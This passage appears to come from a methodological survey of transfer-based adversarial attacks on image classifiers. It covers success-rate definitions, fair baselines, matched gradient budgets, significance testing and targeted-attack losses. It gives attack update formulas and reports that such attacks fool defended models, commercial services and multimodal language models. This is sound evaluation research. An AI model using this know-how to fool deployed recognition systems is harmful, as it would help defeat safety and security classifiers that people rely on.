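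Yu and colleagues used a third denominator, the number of images that fooled the surrogate. Their fooling rate is the share of those images that also fool the victim. For iterative attacks, it is almost the same as the success rate. In the benchmark, I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 996 images and VGG-16 on 365, so its fooling rate on VGG-16 would be between 36.2 and 36.6 percent, compared with a success rate of 36.5 percent. The two rates can differ much more for FGSM, which fooled ResNet-50 on only 492 images and VGG-16 on 546. Its fooling rate could be anywhere from 8 to 100 percent, depending on how many images fooled both models. The fooling rate also leaves out images that fool the victim but not the surrogate, although these are useful to a transfer attacker. Yu and colleagues required only their seven surrogates to classify the clean images correctly, so their rates on the other eleven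 victims may include images that those victims misclassified even before the attack.

### What an average contains

Benchmarks often reduce each attack to one number. The averages that Wang and colleagues print cover all thirteen models, including the surrogate. The other rows in this table are recalculated from their results:

| Models averaged | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
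| All thirteen, as printed | 30.3% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 49.6% |
| The twelve victims | 28.7% | 21.7% | 33.1% | 45.6% |
| The seven victims without defences | 28.5% | 19.6% | 34.3% | 50.9% |
| The five defences | 28.9% | 24.6% | 31.5% | 38.1% |

Including the surrogate, which is almost certain to fail, adds 7.7 points to I-FGSM's printed average but only 3.8 to FGSM's, which disguises how poorly I-FGSM transfers. FGSM leads I-FGSM by 2.6 points in the first row and by 8.9 on the undefended victims. DIM's lead over MI-FGSM grows from 11.3 points to 16.6. White-box results are worth reporting, but in a separate column.

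The last row has a different problem, because it makes I-FGSM look more successful against defences than against ordinary networks. Clean errors are a likely reason, since AT, RS and NRP account for nearly all of the total and the results for two of them barely change with the attack. Averaging over such models mixes the effect of the attack with their weakness and shrinks the differences between attacks.

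An average success rate also doesn't show whether the same images fool every victim. If an attack succeeds on half the images for each of two victims, the share that fools both could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent, depending on how much the two halves overlap. Yu and colleagues therefore propose counting how many victims each image fools and, separately, reporting the share of images that fool all of them. They found that images fooling every victim were extremely rare, and no image fooled all 18 models.

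### A reporting checklist

A reader should be able to find the following in any paper that uses these baselines:

- the source and number of the images, how the researchers selected them, and a list of files so that others can use the same ones
- the exact surrogate and victim models, with the source of their weights and the resizing or cropping applied to each
- ε, α and T for every attack, with the pixel scale, and whether α changes when T does
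- the starting point for PGD, the decay factor μ for momentum, and the probability p, resize range and frame size for input diversity
- the number of gradient computations or the running time for each image
- how many settings the researchers tried for each attack, and on which images and victims they chose between them
- the number of seeds, with the mean and spread for attacks that use random numbers
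- whether the attack was untargeted, and the exact numerator and denominator of the success rate
- each victim's clean error on the test images, which can go in the results table as a row labelled "no attack"
- results for each victim separately, with the surrogate left out of any average
- the outcome for each image, in a file that others can download

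## Judging a claimed improvement over the baselines

A sound protocol makes a comparison repeatable, but the right attack to compare with depends on what the paper claims.

### Matching the comparison to the claim

| Claim about the new attack | Comparison that tests it | What both attacks must share |
|---|---|---|
| Its new component improves transfer | I-FGSM with and without the component | starting point, α and T |
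| The component still helps alongside momentum | MI-FGSM with and without the component | the same, plus μ |
| It has a better input transformation | M-DI-FGSM, against a version with the new transformation in place of resizing and padding | the same, plus the number of copies per iteration |
| It is the best attack available | the strongest recent attacks | gradient computations, surrogates and training data |

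Comparison with I-FGSM can isolate a component's effect because I-FGSM contains nothing else that improves transfer. But most new attacks already include momentum, so comparing them with I-FGSM includes momentum's gain in the new component's measured gain. Momentum's gain averages more than 11 points over the twelve victims in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The proper baseline for such an attack is MI-FGSM, its host (the attack to which the researcher adds the new component).

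A new input transformation needs to beat MI-FGSM combined with DI-FGSM's random resizing and padding, which already raise MI-FGSM's average to 45.6 percent. Beating MI-FGSM alone shows only that transforming the image helps, which Xie and colleagues had established by 2018.

To support a claim that an attack is the best, a paper must compare it with strong baselines that have the same resources. Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with baselines designed for attackers who know less. In one case, where the attacker could query the victim model, they strengthened the older baseline with surrogate models and overturned the paper's claim. A transfer attack that uses extra training images or additional surrogates should likewise be compared with baselines that have them too.

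### What a weak comparison hides

The benchmark shows how much the choice matters. Its reported averages include the surrogate, ResNet-50, so the last column below gives averages recalculated for the victim models alone.

| Attack | Type | Average as printed | Twelve victims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | gradient-based | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| AI-FGTM | gradient-based | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| PC-I-FGSM | gradient-based | 38.3% | 33.2% |
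| MI-FGSM | gradient-based | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | gradient-based | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| MEF | gradient-based | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| ATTA | input transformation | 40.2% | 35.3% |
| DIM | input transformation | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| OPS | input transformation | 91.2% | 90.4% |

AI-FGTM replaces the sign function with a smoother one and takes its step-size rule from the Adam optimiser. It appears to gain about 9 points over I-FGSM, but it scored lower than the older MI-FGSM on all twelve victim models. PC-I-FGSM, which corrects a provisional example made by an existing attack, only ties with MI-FGSM.

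VMI-FGSM is an even harder baseline to beat. Wang and He introduced it in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021). It adjusts each gradient in MI-FGSM using gradients from random points nearby. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks the benchmark lists after VMI-FGSM, ten have a lower average than it does. The strongest of the 21 is MEF, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024). MEF samples points around the working image to find regions where the loss is high on average and varies little.

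ATTA trains a small network to imitate the transformations that are most effective at removing a perturbation, then computes gradients through that network. In the printed averages, it scores 1.9 points higher than MI-FGSM, the attack it builds on, but 9.4 points lower than DIM. A paper that reported only the comparison with MI-FGSM would be accurate, but its readers would not learn that DIM performs better.

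Wang and colleagues argue that comparisons have been unfair because researchers have overlooked related baselines, and several have compared new input transformations with gradient-based attacks, which are often weaker. They recommend comparing each attack with others in its category and testing separately how well attacks from different categories combine.

The benchmark's tables show that some later attacks do worse under common settings, but not that each original claim of improvement resulted from a poor choice of baseline. An attack may do worse because it depends on settings that the benchmark changed, or because the benchmark's version differs from the original code. Xiaosen Wang is the first author of both the benchmark and the VMI-FGSM paper, so independent tests of VMI-FGSM are especially useful.

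### Counting gradients

The benchmark runs every attack for ten iterations, but the attacks still use different amounts of computation because some compute many more gradients per iteration than others.

MI-FGSM computes one gradient per iteration, or ten in all. VMI-FGSM computes the gradient at the working image and then N more at random points around it. From these it calculates a correction for the next iteration:

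vₜ₊₁ = (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓJ(xₜ + rᵢ, y) − ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)

Each rᵢ adds a random number between −βε and βε to every pixel value. The next iteration adds vₜ₊₁ to its own gradient before normalising the result and adding it to the running sum. The defaults are N = 20 and β = 1.5, so with ε at 16 the neighbours can differ from the working image by up to 24 per value, more than the attack itself may change. Each iteration takes 1 + 20 = 21 gradients, and ten iterations take 210. (The algorithm never uses the last 20, so 190 would be enough.)

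In Wang and He's tests, MI-FGSM transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 on 43.6 percent of images. VMI-FGSM transferred on 71.7 percent, but it used 21 times as much computation.

Running MI-FGSM for 210 iterations would match the cost but make a poor opponent. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, found that momentum attacks level off within ten iterations and that running them longer can reduce transfer. A better use of the same budget is to keep ten iterations and average the gradient over 21 random neighbours in each:

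| Attack | What each iteration normalises and adds to the running sum | Gradients in ten iterations |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | gradient at the working image | 10 |
| MI-FGSM with averaging | mean gradient over 21 random neighbours | 210 |
| VMI-FGSM | gradient at the working image, plus the correction | 210 |

The difference between the first two rows measures the benefit of averaging, and the difference between the last two measures what variance tuning adds. Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison in TA-Bench, their benchmark of more than 30 methods. They gave a simple baseline the same random noise and number of gradient computations as variance tuning, and the baseline fooled the victim models more often. Two other methods, IR and TAIG, also did worse than baselines with matching augmentations and equal computation. Li and colleagues concluded that the most effective part of these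 methods may be averaging over altered inputs, rather than the mechanisms their papers proposed.

The formula makes this result less surprising. Before normalisation, VMI-FGSM's direction at iteration t is

∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) − ∇ₓJ(xₜ₋₁, y) + the mean gradient around xₜ₋₁

If the gradient hardly changes between iterations, the first two terms nearly cancel, leaving only the average. If it changes a lot, the two terms add the difference between two single-point gradients to the average, which may make the direction noisier.

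*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) builds a control for the number of samples into its design. It starts from MI-FGSM and first defines plain random sampling, which averages the gradients at N random neighbours. The proposed method also computes N gradients, but places each sample at a random distance in the direction of the sign of the previous sample's gradient. Comparing the two at the same N separates the effect of guided placement from the benefit of taking more samples.

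Gradient counts don't depend on hardware, but they leave out some computation, such as training ATTA's transformation network before the attack begins. Running time, which Suya and colleagues prefer, can include this computation, so a paper should ideally report both.

### Rankings with equal numbers of copies

The number of transformed copies used per iteration can also change how methods rank. Several later methods average gradients over many copies, whereas the original DI-FGSM uses one. When Zhao and colleagues tested transfer from Inception v3 to ResNet-50, variance tuning with 20 copies succeeded on 68.6 percent of images and input diversity with one copy on 65.4 percent. When input diversity also used 20 copies, it reached 76.5 percent, about 8 points ahead of variance tuning.

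They then ran five methods with five copies and 50 iterations each, using only each method's core technique. The surrogate was ResNet-50, ε was 16, and all 5,000 images were ones that the study's four convolutional networks classified correctly.

| Method | What it changes | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | resizes and pads | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
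| TI | shifts the image | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
| VT | adds noise | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| SI | scales pixel values | 93.8% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
| Admix | mixes in other images | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% |

The oldest method, DI, came first on every victim model and Admix came last. Wang and colleagues report almost the reverse order, with averages of 56.6 percent for Admix, 52.7 for VMI-FGSM and 49.6 for DIM. By default, Admix and VMI-FGSM use several inputs per iteration and DIM uses one, which could explain much of the reversal. The two studies also differ in momentum and number of iterations, so the number of inputs may not be the only cause.

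Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's success to the diversity of its copies. They measured diversity as the change each transformation caused in the logit of the model's top prediction, which was 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for TI and 0.00039 for SI. This measure does not predict the full order, however, because VT scored 0.000091, lower than SI, yet beat SI on all four victim models.

DIM's reported score of 49.6 percent understates what resizing and padding can do, since DEM, a variant that averages over several resized copies, reached 68.1 percent in the same benchmark. OPS still leads DEM by 23 points, but the tables do not give gradient counts, so readers cannot tell how much of that lead comes from extra computation.

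### Rankings on a stronger host

Li and colleagues also tested whether a method that improves I-FGSM still helps when added to a stronger attack. They searched combinations of existing techniques, allowing one transformed input per iteration. The best combination added noise, dropped random patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the image, and used a form of momentum that looks ahead along the previous gradient. It computed 100 gradients, as I-FGSM did in their tests, and raised the average success rate over ten surrogates from 8.4 to 57.6 percent with ε at 8.

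They then added other published methods to both hosts. The results below are for ResNet-50 as surrogate, converted from victim accuracy to success rates:

| Added method | What it does | On I-FGSM | On the combined host |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.2% | 64.3% |
| LGV | attacks many fine-tuned versions of the surrogate | 25.2% | 68.2% |
| SGM | favours gradients through skip connections | 27.4% | 68.0% |
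| NAA | attacks important internal features | 29.7% | 62.0% |
| FIA | attacks important internal features | 31.5% | 61.8% |
| MoreBayesian | fine-tunes the surrogate into a range of plausible models | 36.6% | 72.9% |
| RFA | uses an adversarially trained surrogate | 52.5% | 57.0% |

Every method improved I-FGSM, but three made the combined host attack worse. RFA ranked first on I-FGSM and last on the combined host, which is consistent with Jiang and Chen's finding that input diversity works poorly with adversarially trained surrogates. LGV had the smallest gain on I-FGSM but was second best on the combined host. A gain over I-FGSM is therefore poor evidence that a method will improve a strong attack.

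Differences between kinds of momentum also almost disappeared when the attacks used the same input transformations. The average success rates for MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and the look-ahead version were within 0.04 points of one another. Without transformations, Zhao and colleagues measured success rates of 85.7, 87.2 and 92.1 percent, respectively, from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

The choice of surrogate can also change which method ranks higher. Li and colleagues compared FIA and NAA, both run with I-FGSM, on ten surrogates. FIA transferred better from ResNet-50 and VGG-19, but NAA transferred better from the other eight. Someone who tested only ResNet-50 and VGG-19 could have concluded that FIA was the better method.

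### Equal limits, unequal perturbations

Attacks with the same ε can still change images by very different amounts. Zhao and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio of their adversarial images, a measure that falls as the overall change grows. It converts to a root-mean-square change per pixel value, r, through

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 ÷ r)

The attack that they call PGD starts at the clean image, so it is I-FGSM in the terms used here.

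| Attack | PSNR | Approximate r, out of a possible 16 | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM ("PGD") | 28.1 | 10.0 | 79.6% | 43.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 24.9 | 14.6 | 85.7% | 55.8% |
| DI, without momentum | 28.0 | 10.2 | 99.0% | 69.8% |

MI-FGSM's perturbations were about 45 percent larger than I-FGSM's, which could account for some or all of its lead. DI's perturbations were only about 1 percent larger, yet it gained 19 points on DenseNet-121 and 26 on Inception v3. Larger perturbations therefore cannot explain the benefit of input diversity here, a possibility the original DI-FGSM experiments left open. MI-FGSM ran for ten iterations and DI for 50, and DI averaged five copies, so the table does not isolate the effect of a single resized copy.

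A paper that claims better directions for its perturbations should also report the perturbations' size, because the improvement may come from using more of the permitted limit.

### Whether a small lead is real

Even a well-matched comparison uses a limited sample of images. For a success rate p on n images, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a rate of 38 percent measured on 1,000 images, the 95 percent margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 41 percent on other images of the same kind.

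That margin applies to one victim. The benchmark's 38.3 percent for MI-FGSM is an average over 13 models tested on the same 1,000 images, and some images are probably easy to attack on most models. The margin for the average is between about 0.7 points, if results on different models are unrelated, and 2.1 points, if every image that fools one model also fools all the models that are easier to fool. AI-FGTM's 2-point deficit could therefore be due to the choice of images, although its losing on every victim makes this less likely.

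Separate margins are the wrong tool for comparing two attacks on the same images, because only the images on which the attacks disagree matter. McNemar's test compares the two kinds of disagreement. If the new attack alone succeeds on b images and the baseline alone on c, the test statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time if the attacks were equally good. Suppose a baseline fools a victim on 380 of 1,000 images and a new attack does so on 410:

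| Only the new attack succeeds | Only the baseline succeeds | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 15.0 | 0.0001 |
| 165 | 135 | 3.0 | 0.08 |
| 254 | 224 | 1.9 | 0.17 |

The lead is 3 points in every row, but only the first row gives strong evidence of a real difference. The last row shows what to expect if the two attacks succeeded independently of each other, and an unpaired test gives the same p-value. Two attacks from the same family usually fool many of the same images, so a paired test can often detect differences that an unpaired test would miss.

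A significant improvement on one victim model does not establish a similar improvement on others. In the 2026 benchmark, VMI-FGSM scored 29.6 points higher than MI-FGSM on the HGD defence but only 1.3 points higher on AT, and testing more images would not remove this variation between victims.

Zhao and colleagues note that none of the original papers for the 23 attacks they tested included any statistical analysis. They repeated their own experiments five times, and the attacks with random elements had standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points. But their test on Google's image-recognition service used only 100 images per attack. The success rates were 55 percent for I-FGSM, 61 percent for MI-FGSM and 65 percent for DI, each with a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the test cannot reliably rank the three.

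### Whether the simple baselines are too weak

The case against the simple baselines is strongest on newer architectures. In the 2026 benchmark, with ResNet-50 as surrogate and ViT as victim, MI-FGSM succeeded on 14.5 percent of images and DIM on 27.5 percent, compared with 68.4 percent for MEF and 90.6 percent for OPS. A new attack could double MI-FGSM's success rate on ViT and still fall far below MEF and OPS. Li and colleagues also object to using plain I-FGSM and MI-FGSM as hosts for new methods, because a method may only reproduce gains that existing transformations already provide. They recommend testing new methods on a stronger combination.

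But a strong combination makes a poor control. It has more settings to tune, and when a new component fails on it, the researcher cannot easily tell whether the component is useless or only conflicts with one of the others. In TA-Bench, adding pixel scaling to the best combination slightly lowered its average success rate, and Li and colleagues suggest that the images had become too distorted for the surrogate to recognise as normal inputs. Testing pixel scaling on I-FGSM or MI-FGSM would show whether it is useless or conflicts with another component. Comparisons with simple attacks can also show whether a complex method needs all its parts, as the matched tests of variance tuning did.

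Old attacks should therefore remain as controls, and a paper that claims state-of-the-art performance should also test a recent attack. Zhao and colleagues similarly advise researchers to examine each attack within its category before combining attacks, instead of simply taking the newest. DI ranked first when the attacks used equal numbers of copies, which shows that an old method can still compete when it gets the same computing budget.

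Researchers also still build on MI-FGSM to attack newer kinds of model. Niu and colleagues used it as the base for their 2025 attack, which they tested on commercial cloud services and on multimodal large language models, which take images as well as text. They report that their attack outperformed state-of-the-art transfer attacks, and a comparison with MI-FGSM alone could not have supported that claim.

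## Running the attacks toward a chosen class

Two small code changes make PGD, MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM target a specific wrong label. Getting another model to output that label is much harder than getting it to make any error, and for several years researchers doubted that simple attacks could do it.

### What changes in each algorithm

The loss takes the chosen label in place of the true one, and the step lowers the loss instead of raising it. For I-FGSM and PGD the update becomes

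xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y_target)))

where "clip" is the usual projection. MI-FGSM builds its running sum from gradients of the new loss and then subtracts:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y_target) ÷ ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y_target)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

DI-FGSM and M-DI-FGSM change in the same way. The starting point and the limit ε stay as they were. If a programmer swaps the label but forgets to flip the sign, the attack moves the input away from the chosen label, which usually makes the surrogate more confident in the label it already predicts.

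On the cat-and-dog surrogate, the two changes make no difference, because moving toward dog is the same as moving away from cat when there are only two labels. With more labels, the two directions can differ. Suppose a network assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.09 for lynx and 0.01 for bus. An untargeted attack can succeed by making lynx the most probable label, whereas an attack aimed at bus has to raise the probability of bus above those of both cat and lynx. Gu and colleagues note that targeted losses usually use only the chosen label, so they don't treat the true label differently from the other labels.

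### Choosing the target

An experimenter can pick the target at random, take the wrong label that the model already considers most likely, or take the one it considers least likely. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, treat these as the average, best and worst cases. The best case is close to an untargeted attack, because the most likely wrong label is where an image tends to go anyway. They measured the effect by moving the target down the model's list of predictions for the clean image, where rank 1 is the original label and rank 1,000 the least likely one:

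| Loss used by the attack | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 37.0% | 25.1% |
| Logit loss | 83.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 65.1% | 52.8% |

The logit loss maximises the target's logit. Cross-entropy does better than the logit loss when the target is the model's second-ranked class but worse at every other rank in the table, so researchers who tested only easy targets would recommend the wrong loss.

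Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, repeated the test with ResNet-50 as surrogate and DenseNet-121 as victim. Their logit-loss scores are within two points of the originals, but their cross-entropy scores are far lower, at 23.7 percent for the 500th label. This is odd, because cross-entropy reached 42.7 percent on the same pair in another of their experiments, which used the dataset's own targets. An unreported difference in set-up seems likely, and the original row is probably safer to rely on.

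Most papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Zhao, Liu and Larson, avoid choosing target labels by using the ImageNet-compatible images, which come with one for each image. A researcher using other images should publish the list of targets, or at least the rule used to choose them.

### The early evidence that target labels do not transfer

For each of their 100 images, Liu and colleagues chose by hand a target label whose meaning was far from that of the true label. They minimised the cross-entropy loss for the target using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel value. The loss had converged by the time they stopped, after 100 iterations. They then counted how often each network predicted the target.

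The targeted success rate was 100 percent on the surrogate and between 0 and 4 percent on the other four networks. Larger perturbations did not help, and counting an attack as successful if the target class was among the victim's top five predictions raised the best rate only to 10 percent.

Single-step attacks mostly failed to produce the target even on the surrogate. This may be because a single step can only reach labels along one line, and the chosen label is usually not among them. Even across the plane that Liu and colleagues drew through the anemone fish photograph, the five networks predicted at most 21 of the 1,000 labels.

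They then attacked four networks together, averaging the probabilities, and tested the images on the fifth:

| Victim | Best single surrogate | Ensemble of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The ensemble perturbations were also larger, with a root-mean-square size of about 30 rather than 23. Size is unlikely to be the main cause, since larger perturbations had not helped with a single surrogate. Each of the three ResNets had two closely related models among the surrogates, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had none, which probably explains much of the gap between the two groups.

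In a second plane, drawn along the direction of an ensemble attack on the fish photograph, the regions where the four surrogates predicted the target lined up well. ResNet-101, which the attack had not used, also had a target region, with nearly the same centre but a much smaller area. An image has to be near the middle of the surrogates' region to fall inside ResNet-101's. Liu and colleagues also submitted images to Clarifai, a commercial classification service with its own set of labels. By their subjective judgement, Clarifai returned labels close to the target for 2 percent of the images made on VGG-16 and 18 percent of those made on an ensemble.

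In Kurakin and colleagues' report on the 2017 competition, the team that came third in the targeted track also found that ten-iteration attacks on a single model generally produced the target class on that model but almost never on others.

### Why cross-entropy stalls

One suspect was the loss. Write z for a logit and p for the probability that softmax computes from it. The cross-entropy for the chosen label is

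J = −ln(p_target) = −z_target + ln(Σ e^zⱼ)

with the sum running over all labels. Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is

∂J/∂z_target = −1 + e^z_target ÷ Σ e^zⱼ = −(1 − p_target)

At p_target = 0.5 this is −0.5, so raising the target's logit by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.05. At p_target = 0.99 it is −0.01, and the same rise lowers the loss by only about 0.001. The attack reaches that point early, because softmax needs only a modest lead: with two labels, a margin of 4.6 between the logits already gives 0.99. The logit loss is

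L = −z_target

and its derivative is −1 whatever the probability. Zhao, Liu and Larson argue that cross-entropy therefore runs out of gradient just when a transfer attack should be pushing further into the target's territory, while the logit loss keeps pushing.

This argument has a gap for the FGSM family, because I-FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and MI-FGSM normalises each gradient. Apart from rounding errors, a smaller gradient cannot by itself slow either attack down.

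The direction of the gradient also differs between the two losses, though, and direction survives the sign function. With respect to the pixels, the cross-entropy gradient is

∇ₓJ = −(1 − p_target) · (∇ₓz_target − Σ qⱼ · ∇ₓzⱼ)

where the sum now covers the other labels and qⱼ is label j's share of the probability that the target does not have. The factor in front is the one that shrinks. The bracket does not shrink with it, and it describes what the attack is trying to do: raise the target's logit while lowering those of its rivals, weighted by their shares. The logit loss keeps only the first term.

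Those shares can be very uneven. If the two strongest rivals have logits of 10 and 5 and the rest are negligible, the first has 99.3 percent of the remaining probability, so nearly all of the cross-entropy gradient on the rival logits falls on that one label.

Weng and colleagues tested a remedy that changes the shares. They divided all the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. At T = 5 the two rivals in the example have shares of 73 and 27 percent. At a very high temperature every rival has nearly the same share, their pulls roughly cancel, and the attack becomes almost identical to one with the logit loss. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, after 300 iterations, the success rates were:

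| T = 0.5 | T = 1 (ordinary cross-entropy) | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5% | 42.7% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

Spreading the effort over more rival classes helped a great deal, and ignoring rivals altogether did slightly worse than an intermediate setting. Zhao, Liu and Larson had found that the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the target's logit with other logits, did worse than the logit loss, and they suspected that suppressing other classes hinders the attack. The temperature results suggest, more narrowly, that the harm comes from concentrating on one or two rivals. On VGG-16, however, T = 5 did worse than the logit loss.

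Weng and colleagues explain the improvement through the logit margin, which is the target's lead over the other labels. When they tracked it on ResNet-50 for 50 images, the margin under cross-entropy rose quickly and then stopped growing, after which all the leading logits fell together. Under the logit loss, both the target's logit and its margin kept growing. If the margin on the surrogate is wide, a victim model that responds less strongly to the same image can still predict the target.

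Gradient size can still matter in code that omits the normalisation. For example, the pseudocode in *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds each raw gradient to the running sum. With no decay, a cross-entropy gradient from when p_target was 0.5 then tends to count about 50 times as much as one from when it was 0.99. The sum hardly changes after the surrogate becomes confident, so the attack keeps pushing in its early directions against the edge of the box. Running cross-entropy with and without normalisation would show how much of its handicap comes from this effect. Checking whether the code normalises gradients is a useful first step when comparing targeted losses.

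### What longer runs achieve

Zhao, Liu and Larson mainly argued that much of the pessimism about targeted transfer came from stopping attacks too soon. Earlier papers had typically allowed 20 iterations or fewer, in line with untargeted attacks, which usually run for ten. Zhao, Liu and Larson ran 300 iterations on the 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, with ε at 16 and α fixed at 2. Without projection, these steps could move a pixel value by 600 brightness levels, 37.5 times the limit, so projection must repeatedly bring values back within it. A run took about three seconds per image on one GPU.

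They also tested three additions to I-FGSM, separately and together: momentum (MI), input diversity (DI) and translation invariance (TI), which blurs the gradient with a small kernel to approximate an average over shifted copies of the image. With the cross-entropy loss, DI alone substantially improved targeted transfer. MI alone and TI alone left it almost as poor as before. Combining all three worked best.

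In the untargeted setting, by contrast, Xie and colleagues found that momentum and input diversity helped about equally. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that momentum only steadies the steps and cannot make the gradients point more accurately toward a particular class, whereas input diversity makes the gradients less specific to the surrogate by using new random copies of the image at every iteration. TI lacks that variety because it uses the same kernel throughout. In practice, MI-FGSM on its own is close to useless as a targeted baseline, though it is a respectable untargeted one. According to Weng and colleagues, most targeted attacks now start from the combination of momentum, input diversity and TI.

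The ablation also qualifies the claim about iterations, since more steps help only when the attack's other components, such as its loss and input diversity, let it benefit from them. The attack by Liu and colleagues ran for 100 iterations and still failed to transfer, but it used cross-entropy and no input diversity.

Weng and colleagues reran the experiment with the authors' code and averaged five runs. The table gives success rates after 20, 100 and 300 iterations, with MI, TI and DI in every attack:

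| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 27.0 / 40.2 / 42.7% | 31.4 / 64.0 / 71.8% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.4 / 27.6 / 29.1% | 23.8 / 55.0 / 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 12.3 / 17.2 / 18.4% | 17.4 / 38.6 / 43.5% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 2.3 / 4.1 / 4.6% | 3.1 / 8.6 / 10.9% |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.3% | 3.5 / 12.0 / 13.9% |
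| Inception v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.6 / 1.3 / 1.9% | 0.6 / 1.9 / 3.0% |

In the first row, the logit loss leads by 4 points after 20 iterations and by 29 after 300. Zhao, Liu and Larson reported 29.3, 63.3 and 72.5 percent for the same pair and loss, so the result reproduces well. However, the two studies share code, so any error in the first would also be present in the second.

With VGG-16 or Inception v3 as surrogate, or Inception v3 as victim, every success rate stayed below 15 percent even after 300 iterations. The extra iterations did not improve the cross-entropy attack from VGG-16. Zhao, Liu and Larson offer two possible explanations but leave the question open. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 both have skip connections, which earlier work had linked to better transfer, and Inception v3 has a complicated design.

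Stopping attacks before they converge can also reverse their ranking. Zhao, Liu and Larson included Po+Trip, an earlier targeted loss meant to fix the shrinking gradient. On ensembles whose members resembled the victim, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy after 20 iterations, averaging 56.8 percent against 51.6 percent. After 100 iterations it trailed, with 84.4 percent against 87.7 percent.

Zhao, Liu and Larson conclude that a targeted attack has to add features of the target class that different networks (and people) recognise, while an untargeted attack only needs to disturb features that are already fragile. This may explain why targeted transfer is hard. When they removed the limit on size, the perturbations began to show recognisable features of the target class. They also started the logit attack from a plain grey image, with ε at 16, and added the resulting perturbation to all 1,000 photographs.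 On average over all possible targets, VGG-16, the network used to compute the perturbation, classified 65.9 percent of the photographs as the target, compared with 20.1 percent when the attack used cross-entropy.

### Targeted attacks since 2024

Zeng and colleagues start from the related idea that networks tend to focus on the same part of an image to recognise its true class, but on different parts to recognise the target class. In one example, an attack on VGG-16 in effect added marmoset features to the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50 focused on the lower right of the image for the marmoset class. The attack failed on all three victim models.

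Their remedy is to spread features of the target class across the whole image. Each iteration divides the image into a grid of 16 blocks, picks nine at random, and places each on its own blank background. The attack then pushes these nine images and the whole image toward the same target. Across 200 images made on VGG-16, the surrogate's area of attention covered 65 percent of ResNet-50's, up from 38 percent.

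They added the scheme to six attacks, all with MI, TI and DI, and ran each for 200 iterations with ε at 16. These are the average success rates from ResNet-50 on Inception v3, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Swin, a vision transformer, with randomly chosen targets:

| Attack | What it does | Alone | With the added blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | uses ordinary cross-entropy | 21.1% | 36.8% |
| Logit | maximises the target's logit | 38.6% | 49.7% |
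| Margin | rescales the logits, as Weng and colleagues proposed | 39.9% | 51.3% |
| SupHigh | also suppresses other high-scoring labels | 40.9% | 54.0% |
| SU | makes the perturbation work on parts of the image | 42.2% | 50.7% |
| CFM | mixes in internal features of other images | 60.9% | 69.8% |

The four attacks from Logit to SU lie within 4 points of one another, so refinements of the loss have added little since 2021. CFM, which makes the target compete with features from other images, gains far more. The added blocks improve every row, but they require the surrogate to process ten images per iteration instead of one. Part of the gain may come from this extra computation, as it did for variance tuning. A fair control would average the gradient over ten random copies of the whole image.

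Targeted attacks still usually fail in harder settings. With the least likely label as the target, the Logit attack averaged 25.8 percent success from ResNet-50, and 36.1 percent with the added blocks. From Inception v3, even CFM with the added blocks averaged only 26.8 percent on random targets.

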